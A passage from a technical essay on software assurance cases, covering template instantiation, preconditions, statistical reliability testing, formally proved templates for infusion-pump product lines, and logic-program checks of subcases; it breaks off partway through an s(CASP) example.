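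If the engineers have not yet written R2, its box in the table is blank, and the procedure leaves the node out. Denney and Pai mention the alternative of keeping the node and marking it as uninstantiated, meaning that its parameter still needs a value. This seems better for an assurance case, since the fifth step of instantiation is to list what is missing, and a reader cannot list nodes that aren't there. Even in the full example, R1, R2 and R3 have values but no support, so in GSN they should carry the "undeveloped" mark until somebody attaches test results or another argument.

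No mark would help if the engineers forgot a hazard. Without the third row of the table, the argument has eight nodes and still ends with the claim that *all* hazards are under control. It satisfies every rule, because the pattern requires one or more hazards and the argument has two. An Assurance 2.0 case would also need the side-claim that the analysis has found every hazard.

Denney and Pai's full hazard pattern is a second example of confusing labels. One passage of their report labels the goal about a hazard's cause G3 and the goal about the safety requirement G4, and a later passage swaps the labels. The letter m stands for a mode of failure in one node and a mitigation in another. Software that replaced m by name alone could put "geofence monitor" in both nodes, but a tool that also uses the types "mode" and "mitigation" can tell the two apart.

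Denney and Pai's published procedure could not yet fill in the static-analysis claim, because it allows only one parameter per node and that claim has six. They left nodes with several parameters to future work. When a parameter occurs in several nodes, they repeat it and its data in the table. This works, but it means entering the same value more than once, and the entries may differ.

### Errors that remain

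Denney and Pai expect automatic instantiation to free engineers and assessors to work on questions that need knowledge of the system, such as which pattern to use and what evidence to ask for. Reviewers can also look for faulty reasoning in the pattern, which is smaller than its instances. They still need to review the values filled into the pattern, because an argument with correct syntax can be wrong.

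A value may have the wrong type. If the hazard and requirement columns both accept any text, an engineer who pastes them in the wrong order gets a well-formed argument containing the claim that the requirement "loss of the radio link" holds. Separate types for hazards and requirements prevent this, but an engineer could still swap R2 and R3, which are both requirements. In the resulting argument, the claim that the drone copes with a flat battery would rest on showing that it starts for home when it loses the radio link.

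A binding may also be inconsistent. For example, the top claim may be about version 2 of the safety monitor while the analysis report is about version 1, so the evidence supports a slightly different claim from the one the argument needs. Mechanical replacement keeps the template's own text consistent, but the report comes from outside the template, and its title may not include a version number. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend packaging evidence with information about its origin, including software versions, and sealing the package, for instance with a cryptographic checksum. A reviewer can then compare the version in the package with the version in the claim.

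Sometimes every object in a claim is right but the environment has changed. In Murugesan and colleagues' example, Tim's driving licence might come from a different state from the one where the game takes place. The licence is genuine and his, but it belongs to another environment. Something similar can happen with static analysis. A tool may correctly show that a calculation never exceeds the largest number a 32-bit processor can store in one piece, but the same calculation may overflow if the manufacturer later moves the program to a 16-bit processor. An author who records the environment only as "intended environment" can easily miss the change, since the label stays the same.

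The hardest errors to find are those where an item fits a parameter in name only. In the ArduCopter example, the value of C is "ArduCopter". Varadarajan and colleagues introduce ArduCopter as autopilot software, while Murugesan and colleagues introduce it as an unmanned aerial vehicle. The assurance case covers only a safety-critical part of the software, which other researchers in the ARCOS programme wrote and formally verified. An analysis of that part provides little evidence about the rest of the autopilot and none about the motors. If the author has listed "ArduCopter" under the type "code", however, a tool that compares values with the list will accept it whichever of the three is meant. A more exact value, such as the name and version of a particular set of files, would remove most of the ambiguity, but the author has to notice it first.

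## Preconditions: when a template may be used

An author can fill in every parameter correctly and still have chosen an unsuitable template. The template's side-claims about suitability should reveal this, but the author may work on the rest of the subcase for weeks before discovering that one of them is false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore make some of these side-claims preconditions, which the author checks first.

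For Shankar and colleagues' template about requirements in the CLEAR notation, a precondition would be "requirements for x are written in CLEAR". CLEAR describes how a software component's outputs and internal state depend on its inputs, precisely enough for tools to analyse. Shankar and colleagues generate tests from CLEAR requirements and examine the requirements with a model checker called Sally. A team whose requirements are in ordinary English cannot use these tools on them, so it could not supply the evidence the template requires. Someone can check the precondition by opening the requirements file.

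Logically, a precondition K is one more premise, like the side-claim W:

(K ∧ W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) ⊃ C

The order of the premises does not affect the formula. If K is false, the formula is still true, because an implication with a false left-hand side is always true. But it then gives no reason to believe or doubt C. The English requirements may still be correct, in which case the team needs a different theory to show that they are.

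The author has to support K at some stage anyway, so checking it first adds no work if K is true and saves the remaining work if it is false. For the same reason, every side-claim that can be checked before the work starts should be a precondition. Many cannot be, because they depend on the work itself. Until a hazard analysis is done, for example, nobody can show that it found every hazard, although for some templates a proof made in advance can establish what completeness requires.

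Some preconditions may take months to establish, such as the completeness of the requirements-based tests in Varadarajan and colleagues' MC/DC theory. This precondition still belongs at the beginning, because the argument from coverage fails without it. Preconditions that are easy to check, like the one about CLEAR, can also serve as filters when software searches a library of templates.

### Conditions before and after application

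In their 2024 paper, Varadarajan and colleagues add postconditions, which the author must meet after applying a theory. The preconditions can be side-claims or selected subclaims. There are three postconditions:

- The author has supplied evidence for every evidence obligation.
- The objects, properties and environments in the subcase match those in the theory's definition.
- The author has dealt with every standing defeater, either by refuting it with evidence or by accepting it as a residual risk.

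To accept a defeater, the author has to provide evidence that it is true and justify why the remaining risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that tolerates two faults. A third fault could still occur during a mission, so the developers estimate its likelihood and consequences and record their decision.

If a precondition is false, the author should usually look for another template. If a postcondition fails because an analysis report is missing, the subcase is unfinished, but the template may still be suitable.

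The terms "precondition" and "postcondition" come from programming, where the calling code must establish the precondition and the subroutine then guarantees the postcondition. With a template, the author is responsible for both, because using a template does not guarantee that somebody will run the tests.

### A worked example: statistical testing

Some theories end in a calculation, so we can see exactly how much a failed precondition changes the result. In statistical testing, engineers choose test cases at random, giving each the same probability it has in real use. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) explained the method to suppliers of the European Space Agency in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*.

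The simplest version applies to software that acts only on demand, such as a protection system that must shut down a nuclear reactor when a measurement goes out of range. Each such occasion is a demand, and reliability is usually measured as the probability of failure on demand. The target for the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was 0.001 (Salako and Zhao, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022).

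A template for this theory could have the top claim "software S fails on a demand in environment E with probability below p". Its main evidence obligation would be a record of n test demands without a failure. A calculation step connects the two:

1. Let q be the true probability of failure on demand. If the demands are independent, the chance that n of them in a row succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ.
2. If q were p or higher, that chance would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ.
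3. A run of n successes therefore supports the claim that q is below p with confidence 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.001 and 99% confidence, 0.999ⁿ must be no more than 0.01, so n, the number of demands, must be at least 4,603. Making p ten times smaller requires about ten times as many demands.

Here, 99% confidence means that software that misses the target would handle 4,603 demands without failure in at most one test campaign out of a hundred. This is not the same as a 99% probability that the software meets the target, which also depends on how plausible this was before testing. Strigini and Littlewood give a Bayesian calculation that starts from such prior probabilities. If all values of q from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, the required number is almost the same, at 4,602 demands. If the software fails once, the total rises to 6,635.

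Safety assessors told Ladkin that many developers simply put their operating records into formulas of this kind. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, answer that this generally does not work, because the conditions behind the mathematics do not hold. Their list of conditions is long, but most of it falls under four preconditions:

- The test demands are representative of the demands in real use.
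- The demands are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the probability of failure on the next.
- The test oracle recognises every failure.
- The software that enters service is the software that the engineers tested.

### What each failure does to the result

The operational profile is the set of probabilities of the different demands in real use. Littlewood and Wright, in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, say the aim is for sequences of test cases to have the same statistical properties as those in real operation. This is hard to achieve. Strigini and Littlewood describe control software that behaves very differently within a narrow range of critical temperatures. These temperatures occur 1% of the time, but a random number generator with a small flaw produces the wrong proportion of them.

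Suppose the software fails on 20% of demands in the critical range and never elsewhere. Its true probability of failure is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, twice the limit. With a correct generator, it would have about one chance in 10,000 of passing all 4,603 demands. If the generator produces critical temperatures only 0.1% of the time, the probability of failure per test drops to 0.0002 and the software has a 40% chance of passing, but the formula still gives 99% confidence.

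Profiles can also be wrong because they ignore dependencies between inputs. In another of Strigini and Littlewood's examples, 45% of the patients in a hospital are male and 10% are pregnant. A generator that treats sex and pregnancy as independent will make 4.5% of its test cases pregnant men.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test profile be identical to the real one, because a similar profile can still hide a serious failure. A particular combination of inputs puts some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its critical function. The supplier would probably leave that mode out of the operating records as irrelevant. If the same combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the two profiles differ in only one input.

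Independence can fail even when every individual demand is realistic. Strigini and Littlewood give several reasons. A failure may corrupt the software's memory and cause the next one, or an overloaded computer may stay overloaded. In control software, successive inputs are usually close together, so one failure suggests that the inputs have entered a region where the software is faulty. To calculate the effect, Salako and Zhao use a model with a second quantity, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance that all n demands succeed becomes

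(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − λ)q / (1 − q))ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor is the chance that the first demand succeeds. The fraction in the second factor is the chance that a failure follows a success, which is lower when failures come in clusters. If λ equals q, the demands are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.001, the model gives these results:

| λ | Average length of a run of failures | Confidence after 4,603 successes | Successes needed for 99% |
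|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 99% | 4,603 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 90% | About 9,200 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 37% | About 46,000 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.1% | No number is enough |

If the overall failure rate stays the same but failures come in runs of ten, the runs start a tenth as often, so a test needs ten times as many demands to have the same chance of encountering one. When λ is 1, the outcome of the first demand determines the outcomes of all the others, so repeating the test adds no information.

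An assessor seldom knows λ, so Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs. In one example, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that success or failure on one demand makes the same outcome more likely on the next. As successes accumulate, this lowest confidence first rises much as it would for independent demands, then peaks and falls towards zero. A very long run of successes could mean that the software is reliable, but it could also mean that the tests are too easy or the oracle misses failures, and the calculation gives those other explanations more and more weight. Their follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that in some circumstances a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than no failures would.

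These are worst-case results, and an assessor with good evidence of independence need not accept them. Ladkin and Littlewood note that some nuclear protection systems return to a fixed initial state after every demand, which makes independence credible. They contrast this with a customer who wants to use an operating system in a critical application and has records of about 100 million hours without a failure. That would be more than enough if each hour were an independent trial. But the operating system's memory carries over from hour to hour, so only a whole session from start-up to shut-down can count as one trial, and a session's exact sequence of inputs will almost never recur. Even separate sessions may be connected. The Linux kernel, for example, leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers.

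An imperfect oracle has a simpler effect. If it recognises a proportion O of failures, each test reveals a failure with probability Oq, and Strigini and Littlewood's formula for the confidence becomes 1 − (1 − Op)ⁿ. After 4,603 demands, an oracle that recognises 90% of failures reduces the confidence from 99% to 98.4%, and one that recognises half of them reduces it to 90%. With the 90% oracle, 5,115 demands restore the confidence to 99%. A theory could therefore replace the precondition "the oracle recognises every failure" with a parameter O and a side-claim about its value. More projects could then use the template, but those with an imperfect oracle would need more testing to reach the same confidence.

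However, the side-claim about O may be hard to support because O depends on which faults the software has. Engineers often test control software against a plant simulator that also serves as the oracle. If the people who built the simulator and the people who wrote the software misunderstood the plant in the same way, the tests cannot reveal the resulting fault, so O is 0 for that fault even if the oracle performs well on others.

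The precondition that the software stays unchanged causes a problem when a test reveals a fault. Suppose the software fails on demand 3,000. Under the Bayesian calculation above, the engineers could leave the fault in place and continue to 6,635 demands. If they correct it, they have a different program, so the count returns to zero and they need another 4,602 demands, making 7,602 in all. The calculation thus requires fewer demands if they keep the fault, although no sensible engineer would leave a known fault in a reactor protection system.

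Salako and Zhao describe earlier work by Littlewood and others that relaxes this condition. If there is evidence that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces, some of the confidence in the old system can carry over. The claim "the change did not make the software worse" then replaces the precondition "the software is unchanged". The new claim needs its own support, since a correction can introduce a new fault.

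### What software can check

Software can check some preconditions without human judgement. It can check that a file follows the rules of the CLEAR format, that a tool's version number is on the approved list, and that a log contains at least 4,603 demands. Deciding whether a set of tests is representative requires judgement, because it depends on how the tests relate to future use, for which no records exist.

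Most preconditions fall between these extremes and have a part that software can decide:

| Precondition | Part that software can decide | Part that needs evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements are in CLEAR | The file follows the rules of the notation | The file contains all the requirements |
| Demands are representative | The tests fit the stated profile | The stated profile fits real use |
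| Demands are independent | The log shows a restart before each demand | Nothing that matters survives a restart |
| Oracle is reliable | The oracle is the approved version | The oracle recognises the failures that this software could have |
| Software is unchanged | The tested and installed files have the same checksum | A deliberate change did no harm |

Strigini and Littlewood recommend standard statistical tests for comparing generated inputs with a profile. One such test, the chi-squared test, adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the categories of input. In the temperature example, the profile calls for about 46 critical temperatures in 4,603 demands, but the flawed generator would produce about five. This gives a chi-squared value of about 37, whereas a correct generator would exceed 6.6 only once in a hundred campaigns. Software could therefore catch the flawed generator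 before anyone relied on the tests, but it could not detect that the profile's 1% was a bad estimate. Somebody would have to check that estimate by studying the plant or obtaining records from a similar one.

Separating the two parts helps even when the difficult one remains, because a reviewer who knows that software has compared the tests with the profile can concentrate on where the profile came from. A tool may display a single tick against "demands are representative" when it has made only that comparison. An author can prevent this by writing the two parts as separate preconditions.

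For GSN patterns, the conditions of use are usually plain text. *OntoGSN* (2025) describes a formal vocabulary for GSN arguments that stores a pattern's applicability as an annotation. The vocabulary has separate properties for limits on how many times an element may occur. A program can check an argument against those limits, but it can only display the applicability annotation for a person to read.

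### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which a developer assured assessors that a piece of moderately critical software did not depend on GPS signals. The software did not need location information, and the developer had deliberately avoided functions known to rely on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. All earlier tests had taken place with GPS available. A team could have believed it met all four preconditions without ever considering whether the software needed GPS to be available.

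Test equipment can introduce hidden conditions too. In one of Strigini and Littlewood's examples, a program handles incoming messages and has to choose when several are waiting. If a simulator runs more slowly than the real plant, messages arrive further apart, so the program seldom has more than one to choose from and the tests provide little evidence about how it chooses. It is easy to check that the simulator runs at the speed of the plant, but somebody first has to realise that the speed matters.

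Practical testing also relies on simplifications. Testers of a telephone exchange may assume that the local area code does not affect failures, and so test a few typical locations instead of hundreds. Strigini and Littlewood accept such assumptions when facts support them, but warn that people often make them without noticing. The area code assumption would be wrong if exchanges in places with two-digit codes behaved differently from those with three-digit codes.

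One response is to add a general precondition. Ladkin and Littlewood require very high assurance that there are no confounding factors, such as unrecorded features of the environment. Like the side-claim W, this makes the doubt part of the argument, but it doesn't show an author where to look for such factors. The best support for it probably comes from changing something that supposedly makes no difference and seeing what happens, as the assessors did with the jammer.

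Once someone discovers a hidden condition, the theory's owners can add it as a precondition or a standing defeater. Existing cases are harder to correct. They address only the old preconditions, so someone has to find every case that cites the theory and check the new condition in each. This is much easier if each case records which version of the theory it used.

### Conditions that lapse after deployment

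A condition that is true at approval can later become false. Changes in files are the easiest to detect. Varadarajan and colleagues demonstrated such detection with the Evidential Tool Bus, a DesCert tool that tracks which results depend on which files. They simulated a code update that made the software depend on a version of the log4j library with a known vulnerability. The tool detected the changed files and reran the Checker Framework and a security analysis, which found that a security property no longer held. The Clarissa software then generated a defeater and attached it to the affected claim in the assurance case.

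Other conditions can stop holding even when no file has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that advances elsewhere could make a cryptographic key too short. The encryption software would still be the version the assessors approved, but the claim that an attacker cannot break it would be false.

Reliability claims are exposed to changes in use. Suppose a protection system fails on 0.05% of demands while its plant is running normally and on 0.5% of demands while the plant is restarting. If 5% of demands come during restarts, the overall probability of failure is

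0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.000725

which is below the limit of 0.001. If the owners start to shut the plant down more often and the share rises to 20%, the result is

0.80 × 0.0005 + 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.0014

The software now misses its target, although nobody has changed it. For this reason, Strigini and Littlewood recommend testing each mode of operation separately. Engineers can then calculate reliability for a new mix of modes without new tests, provided reliability within each mode has not changed.

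To use this method, somebody has to notice that the mixture has changed. For a telephone exchange that handles thousands of calls an hour, software could compare recent calls with the test profile every day. A reactor protection system might receive only two real demands a year. If a dangerous kind of demand rose from 0.1% to 1% of the total, one would occur on average every 50 years, so operators could not detect the change by counting demands. They would have to watch for its causes, such as a new operating schedule or a replacement sensor, and the assurance case would have to specify which of these require the precondition to be checked again.

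## Proving a template sound before it is used

If a template's list of preconditions is incomplete, a user can establish every precondition on it and still reach a false conclusion. For some templates, a mathematical proof can rule this out in advance. Someone writes the parent claim, the subclaims and the preconditions in logic, and proves that the subclaims entail the parent claim whenever the preconditions hold. The parameters remain variables in the proof, so the result holds for every instance of the template.

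### Dividing a claim over a set

Viger and colleagues at the University of Toronto proposed a simple template of this sort, domain decomposition, for claims about every member of a set. *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) formalised it in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

Let S be the set and P the property. The parent claim is that P(x) is true for every x in S. The user supplies a finite number of sets, X₁ to Xₙ, and each set Xᵢ gives one subclaim: P(x) is true for every x in Xᵢ. The template has one condition,

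S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

which means that every member of S belongs to at least one of the sets. The proof is short:

1. Take any x in S.
2. By the condition, x belongs to at least one of the sets. Call it Xₖ.
3. The subclaim for Xₖ covers everything in Xₖ, so P(x) is true.
4. Since x could have been any member of S, P is true for all of S.

Suppose an infusion pump, which delivers a drug to a patient at a steady rate, accepts whole-number rates from 1 to 100 millilitres per hour. The parent claim is that the pump is accurate at every rate. If an engineer shows that it is accurate from 1 to 50 and from 50 to 100, the claim follows, even though both ranges include 50.

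Suppose the engineer had instead divided the rates into those below 50 and those above 50. The pump's program has one routine for the low rates and another for the high ones, and at exactly 50 neither runs, so the patient gets nothing. Both subclaims are true, but the parent claim is false. The engineer can find this fault by checking the condition, which fails because 50 is in S but in neither set.

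Murphy and colleagues print the condition backwards in their English description of the template, requiring the union of the sets to lie within S. The faulty division would meet that condition, since the rates below 50 and the rates above 50 all lie within S. Lean could not have accepted a proof with the condition reversed, because the result would be false, and the group's later article prints the condition correctly. But Lean checks only the formula, so its check would not have protected an engineer who worked from the English description.

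Software can easily check the condition when S is a set of a hundred whole numbers. When S is "all hazards of the drone", there is no complete list to compare with the sets, so the condition becomes the familiar side-claim that the analysis has found every hazard. The proof shows that the step needs no other condition, but somebody still has to support this one.

### A general definition, and a template for model checking

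In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, published in November 2025, the Toronto group defines a template as three things:

- a property P that the template can establish for a model M, where "model" may mean a state machine, a program or simply a set;
- a function that takes data x from the user and returns a finite list of subclaims, G₁ to Gₙ;
- a condition K on the data and the model.

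The template is valid if, for every x and every M,

K(x, M) ⊃ ((G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ) ⊃ P(M))

This has the same form as a step in Assurance 2.0, with K as the side-claim. However, the group uses "valid" in a stronger sense than Bloomfield and Rushby, who use it only to describe how the boxes connect. When a step's claims are written in logic, a Lean proof replaces part of the judgement that Bloomfield and Rushby leave to people.

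The group's main example is a template for model checking. The parent claim is that whenever model M raises an alarm, it later reaches a safe state. The user supplies a specification ψ in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. There are three subclaims:

- In every sequence of events that satisfies ψ, a safe state follows each alarm.
- The model checker found no violation of ψ in M.
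- Whenever the model checker finds no violation, every possible run of the model satisfies ψ.

The condition is that the engineers checked the same model that the parent claim is about. The proof then joins two inclusions:

runs of M ⊆ sequences that satisfy ψ ⊆ sequences in which a safe state follows each alarm

The second and third subclaims imply the first inclusion, and the first subclaim implies the second inclusion. The condition would catch a report on the wrong version of the model, even though it looks trivial.

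In the group's illustration, the model checker's output supports the subclaim that it found no violation, and expert opinion supports the other two. The step from these three subclaims to the conclusion is certain, but the conclusion still depends on the experts' judgement.

The 2024 version of this example had a fourth subclaim, that the model represents the real system. The 2025 version doesn't need it because its parent claim is only about the model. Both steps are correct, but an author who placed the 2025 template directly beneath a claim about a real pump would leave out the necessary subclaim that the model represents the pump.

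Templates can also work in sequence. One of the group's templates runs a query that finds every alarm state in a model, and the enumeration template then creates a subclaim for each state found. The first template needs support for two further subclaims, that the query describes exactly the alarm states and that the search software returns exactly what the query describes. A program can produce a complete list of alarm states because a model has a finite number of states, whereas nobody has a complete list of real-world hazards.

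### From one product to a family

Manufacturers often build a family of products, called a product line, from one design. Ten optional features allow up to 1,024 products, far too many for separate assurance cases. The Toronto group writes one case for the family and labels each claim with the products it concerns. Software can then extract the case for any one product by removing the claims that don't apply to it.

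To use a template in such a case, someone has to lift it, which means adapting it to accept data about the whole family. The lifted template is correct if applying it and then extracting the part for one product always gives the same subclaims as extracting that product's data first and then applying the original template.

Murphy and colleagues proved in Lean that lifting a template correctly preserves its soundness. If the original template is valid and its condition holds for every product, the lifted template's subclaims entail the parent claim for every product. This is because the lifted template gives each product the same subclaims as the original would, the condition holds for that product, and the original is valid.

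The condition has to hold for every product. Suppose the basic pump accepts rates up to 100, but a model with programmable infusion accepts rates up to 150. The sets 1 to 50 and 50 to 100 cover every rate of the basic pump but miss the programmable model's rates above 100.

Analysis tools can be lifted too. A lifted model checker examines the whole product family in one run. The template then includes a subclaim that the lifted checker gives the same result for each product as an ordinary model checker would, and this subclaim generally needs support only once.

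The group tried the method on a family of infusion pumps, starting from another project's model of a generic pump. In their 2024 study, the pumps had six optional features and were subject to two rules. A pump for several drugs must check which drug is loaded, and a pump with programmable infusion must check the infusion rate. Of the 64 combinations of features, 36 obey both rules.

The 2025 study began with five features and 20 permitted products. Its top claim was that after an alarm, the pump immediately stops giving the drug. A lifted query found the alarm states and recorded which products have each one, and the enumeration template turned the states into subclaims. For the excessive-dose-rate alarm, a single run of the lifted model checker covered every product that checks its infusion rate and found no violation.

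This was only part of an assurance case. The branch still lacked evidence that the temporal-logic formula expressed the intended property, and the group left the other alarms to be handled by the same procedure.

### Which parts survive a change

The 2025 article also has a method for determining which parts of a case remain valid when the system changes. The analysis labels each claim, step and item of evidence "reuse" if it still holds, "revise" if it no longer does, and "recheck" if the analysis is inconclusive.

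The analysis first works down from the top claim. It puts the new model into the claims and regenerates the subclaims of each affected step, provided it can find data that satisfy the template's condition. It labels the step "reuse" if the old case already has all the new subclaims and "revise" if any are missing. It labels a step written without a template "recheck", along with everything beneath it, because the software has no definition of what would make such a step sound.

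The analysis then works upwards from the evidence. Each claim takes the worst label among its step and its subclaims, where "revise" is the worst and "reuse" the best. Analyses that need a lot of computation do not always have to be rerun. For some model-checking results, a quick comparison of the old and new models can show that the result still holds.

To test the method, the group made two changes to the pump family. They added programmable infusion as a new feature, with its own alarm for unsafe rates, and they gave every pump with a display a screen showing past infusions. Together the changes added eight states and 41 transitions to the model. The results for the top claim were as follows:

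| Products | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pumps without a display | Reuse | Their part of the model has not changed |
| Existing pumps with a display | Recheck | The model has changed, and no tool was available to tell whether the old model-checking result still holds |
| New pumps with programmable infusion | Revise | The old case never covered them, and their new alarm has no subclaim |

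A manufacturer could therefore keep selling the pumps without a display while engineers rechecked the others, and the engineers would know which result to recheck. Evidence that does not concern the pump, such as the evidence that the model checker is reliable, keeps the label "reuse" throughout.

The group counts 25 permitted products after the change, but its published rules allow only 13 because they make hardware monitoring compulsory. If monitoring were optional, the rules would allow 26. The theorems do not depend on this count, but they cover exactly the products that the rules permit, so a mistake in the rules could leave a product on the market that the assurance case does not cover.

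The software is less complete than the theory. It does not verify a template when somebody uses it, so people must have verified the template by hand beforehand. It also lacks the general procedure for rechecking steps and has only special procedures for individual templates. The group describes the case study as narrow and designed to demonstrate the method, and would like to repeat it with engineers in industry.

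### Proof as evidence

Two projects with roots at the University of York use formal proof lower down in the case, where claims meet evidence.

*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) uses another proof assistant, Isabelle. Isabelle's documents can mix ordinary text with links to definitions and theorems. The paper extends them to hold assurance cases in SACM, a standard format that covers both GSN and CAE. Isabelle checks that each link leads to something that exists and is of the right kind, and checks again after every edit. The argument itself stays outside Isabelle's logic, so an author can record that two subclaims support a parent claim without proving that they entail it.

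Foster and colleagues' case study was Tokeneer, a system that controls the door of a secure area by reading a visitor's card and fingerprint. Its original developers had specified it formally and passed an independent security assessment, and researchers have since used it as a benchmark. Foster's team rebuilt the specification in Isabelle, with 60 state variables and 38 main operations, and proved three security properties for which the original documents had given only semi-formal arguments. The proofs required a few invariants (conditions that must remain true at all times) that were missing from the original specification and that its developers and assessors had overlooked.

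*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English, using sentence templates. Software translates the requirement into a formal statement, and a suitable tool (the model checkers FDR or PRISM, or Isabelle) then checks the engineer's model of the robot against it. The result becomes evidence in the assurance case. The researchers tried this on four systems, including a robot that removes screws and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. If the model changes, the evidence can be updated automatically, but if a requirement changes, a person has to rewrite it.

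Yan and colleagues' templates are for sentences rather than arguments, and nothing in their process proves that the steps higher in the assurance case are sound. However, their software can produce the specification and result that the Toronto template for model checking needs.

### Is the formality worth its cost?

Before he reconstructed the argument in DO-178C with Holloway, Patrick Graydon had questioned the value of formalising assurance arguments. *Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) examined twenty papers that proposed formalising assurance or similar arguments. Six stated or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none offered substantial evidence for this. The drawback seemed clearer, because managers, operators and maintenance engineers all need to read a safety case and many of them cannot read formal logic. In one of the projects,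 some industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal part.

Graydon also doubts that proof would catch the errors that matter. Software can find faults in an argument's form, such as a conclusion that also appears among the premises, but not faults that depend on what the words mean. In his example, a short logic program takes the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but "bank" has two meanings. Greenwell and colleagues had found fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined, and by Graydon's analysis, formal checking alone cannot detect fallacies of those kinds.

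In 2010, Rushby argued for making part of a safety case formal, so that software could check the parts that suit logic and scarce experts could concentrate on the rest. He later suggested that assessors could remove an assumption and see where the proof fails. But he accepted that the benefit depends on how often real safety cases contain faulty logic, and he called for experiments to find out. Human review also has weaknesses. When two people reviewed each of the three industrial cases, they found noticeably different flaws.

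Graydon replies that reviewers cannot skip the formal part. For example, a premise may give a program's running time as measured without interruptions. A reviewer who sees only that premise may approve it, since it is true. Only someone who follows it through the argument will notice that the conclusion is about a system that is constantly interrupted.

Templates weaken the objection about effort, because a specialist proves the template once and everyone else can read the instances in English. They also let a theory's author state the missing condition. A template that uses running times could require them to be measured under conditions that match those of use, just as the model-checking template requires the two models to be the same. Typed parameters would even stop the Desert Bank argument, if somebody had declared riverbanks and financial institutions as different types. In each case,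 a person has to think of the distinction first, but later users then benefit from it.

But the gain is smaller than the word "proof" suggests. Few engineers would dispute the four-line proof of domain decomposition. They are much more likely to misjudge whether the sets cover everything in their own system, which proving the template cannot settle. Graydon's request for evidence also remains unmet, because the Toronto group did not compare its pump case with one that engineers had written informally.

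A proof about a template cannot establish that its formal claims mean what people take the English to mean. The two pump studies, for example, both formalize stopping the drug when an alarm goes off, but their formulas differ. The 2024 formula required the pump to stay stopped until someone cleared the alarm, while the 2025 formula required only that the pump not be infusing in the state immediately after the alarm. A pump that paused for one step and then resumed, with the alarm still sounding, could satisfy the second formula but not the first. Lean would accept a sound argument for either formula, so only a person who knows what patients need can choose between them.

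The proof also cannot establish that the evidence is true. The model checker examined a model of a generic pump, and the original project's model was never meant to match any single device. If a manufacturer builds a pump with a valve that sometimes sticks open, the drug can keep flowing after the software enters its stopped state, even though the software behaves as the model predicts and every step in the argument is sound.

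## Checking a subcase against its template

A theory's reasoning supports a subcase only if the subcase follows the template. Authors copy subcases from older projects, delete branches that seem unnecessary and reword claims, so the finished subcase may no longer match. Software can check part of the match from how the boxes connect. To check more, it needs the claims in a form it can reason about.

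### Structural checks

ASCE, the editor in which the Clarissa team built its tools, reports unresolved defeaters and claims without evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists similar faults from the GSN standard: unsupported claims, evidence with no clear role in the argument, and circular arguments.

Circular arguments are the hardest of these to see in a large diagram. Suppose an author argues that a coverage tool is reliable because its results agree with the test log, and that the test log is accurate because it agrees with the coverage tool. Each claim has another claim beneath it, so a search for unsupported claims finds nothing. Software can find the circle by following the links down from the top claim and reporting any box it reaches twice on the same path.

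Software can also list the boxes in the template that have no counterpart in the subcase. In the MC/DC theory, this would detect a missing side-claim labelled "equivalence justification", but not one whose text reads "to be confirmed", or an evidence box that contains the coverage report for a different program.

### A subcase as a logic program

Clarissa's semantic checks use the object, property and environment that authors record beside each English claim. ASCE exports the case as an answer set program of facts, rules and exceptions. Evidence becomes facts, argument steps become rules, and the top claim becomes a query for a solver to answer. ASCE also exports the opposite of the top claim as a second query and saves the theories in a separate file.

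The solver, s(CASP), starts from the query and works backwards through the rules that could establish it, so its explanation contains only the claims relevant to that query. Most answer set solvers instead compute complete sets of conclusions from a program.

Without the box numbers and descriptions that ASCE adds, a program for the aircraft door software might look like this:

```
% Types, and the items of each type
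code(door_software).
tool(coverage_tool).
environment(airliner).

% Evidence in the case
claim(door_software, full_mcdc_coverage, airliner).
claim(door_software, tests_use_finished_program, airliner).

% The theory
claim(C, no_unreachable_code, E) :-
    code(C),
    environment(E),
    claim(C, full_mcdc_coverage, E),
    claim(C, tests_use_finished_program, E).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas between conditions mean "and". Names that begin with a capital letter are variables. Under this theory, then, any code C is free of unreachable code in environment E if C has full MC/DC coverage in E and the tests ran on the finished program.

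### Two tests for correct use of a theory

Murugesan and colleagues use s(CASP) to test whether the properties in a subcase match the theory's and whether each binding has the right type. In the program above, the types appear as the conditions `code(C)` and `environment(E)`.

This query asks whether the theory establishes its claim for the door software:

```
?- claim(door_software, no_unreachable_code, airliner).
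```

It succeeds. Slightly tidied, the explanation is:

```
claim(door_software, no_unreachable_code, airliner), because
    code(door_software)
    environment(airliner)
    claim(door_software, full_mcdc_coverage, airliner)
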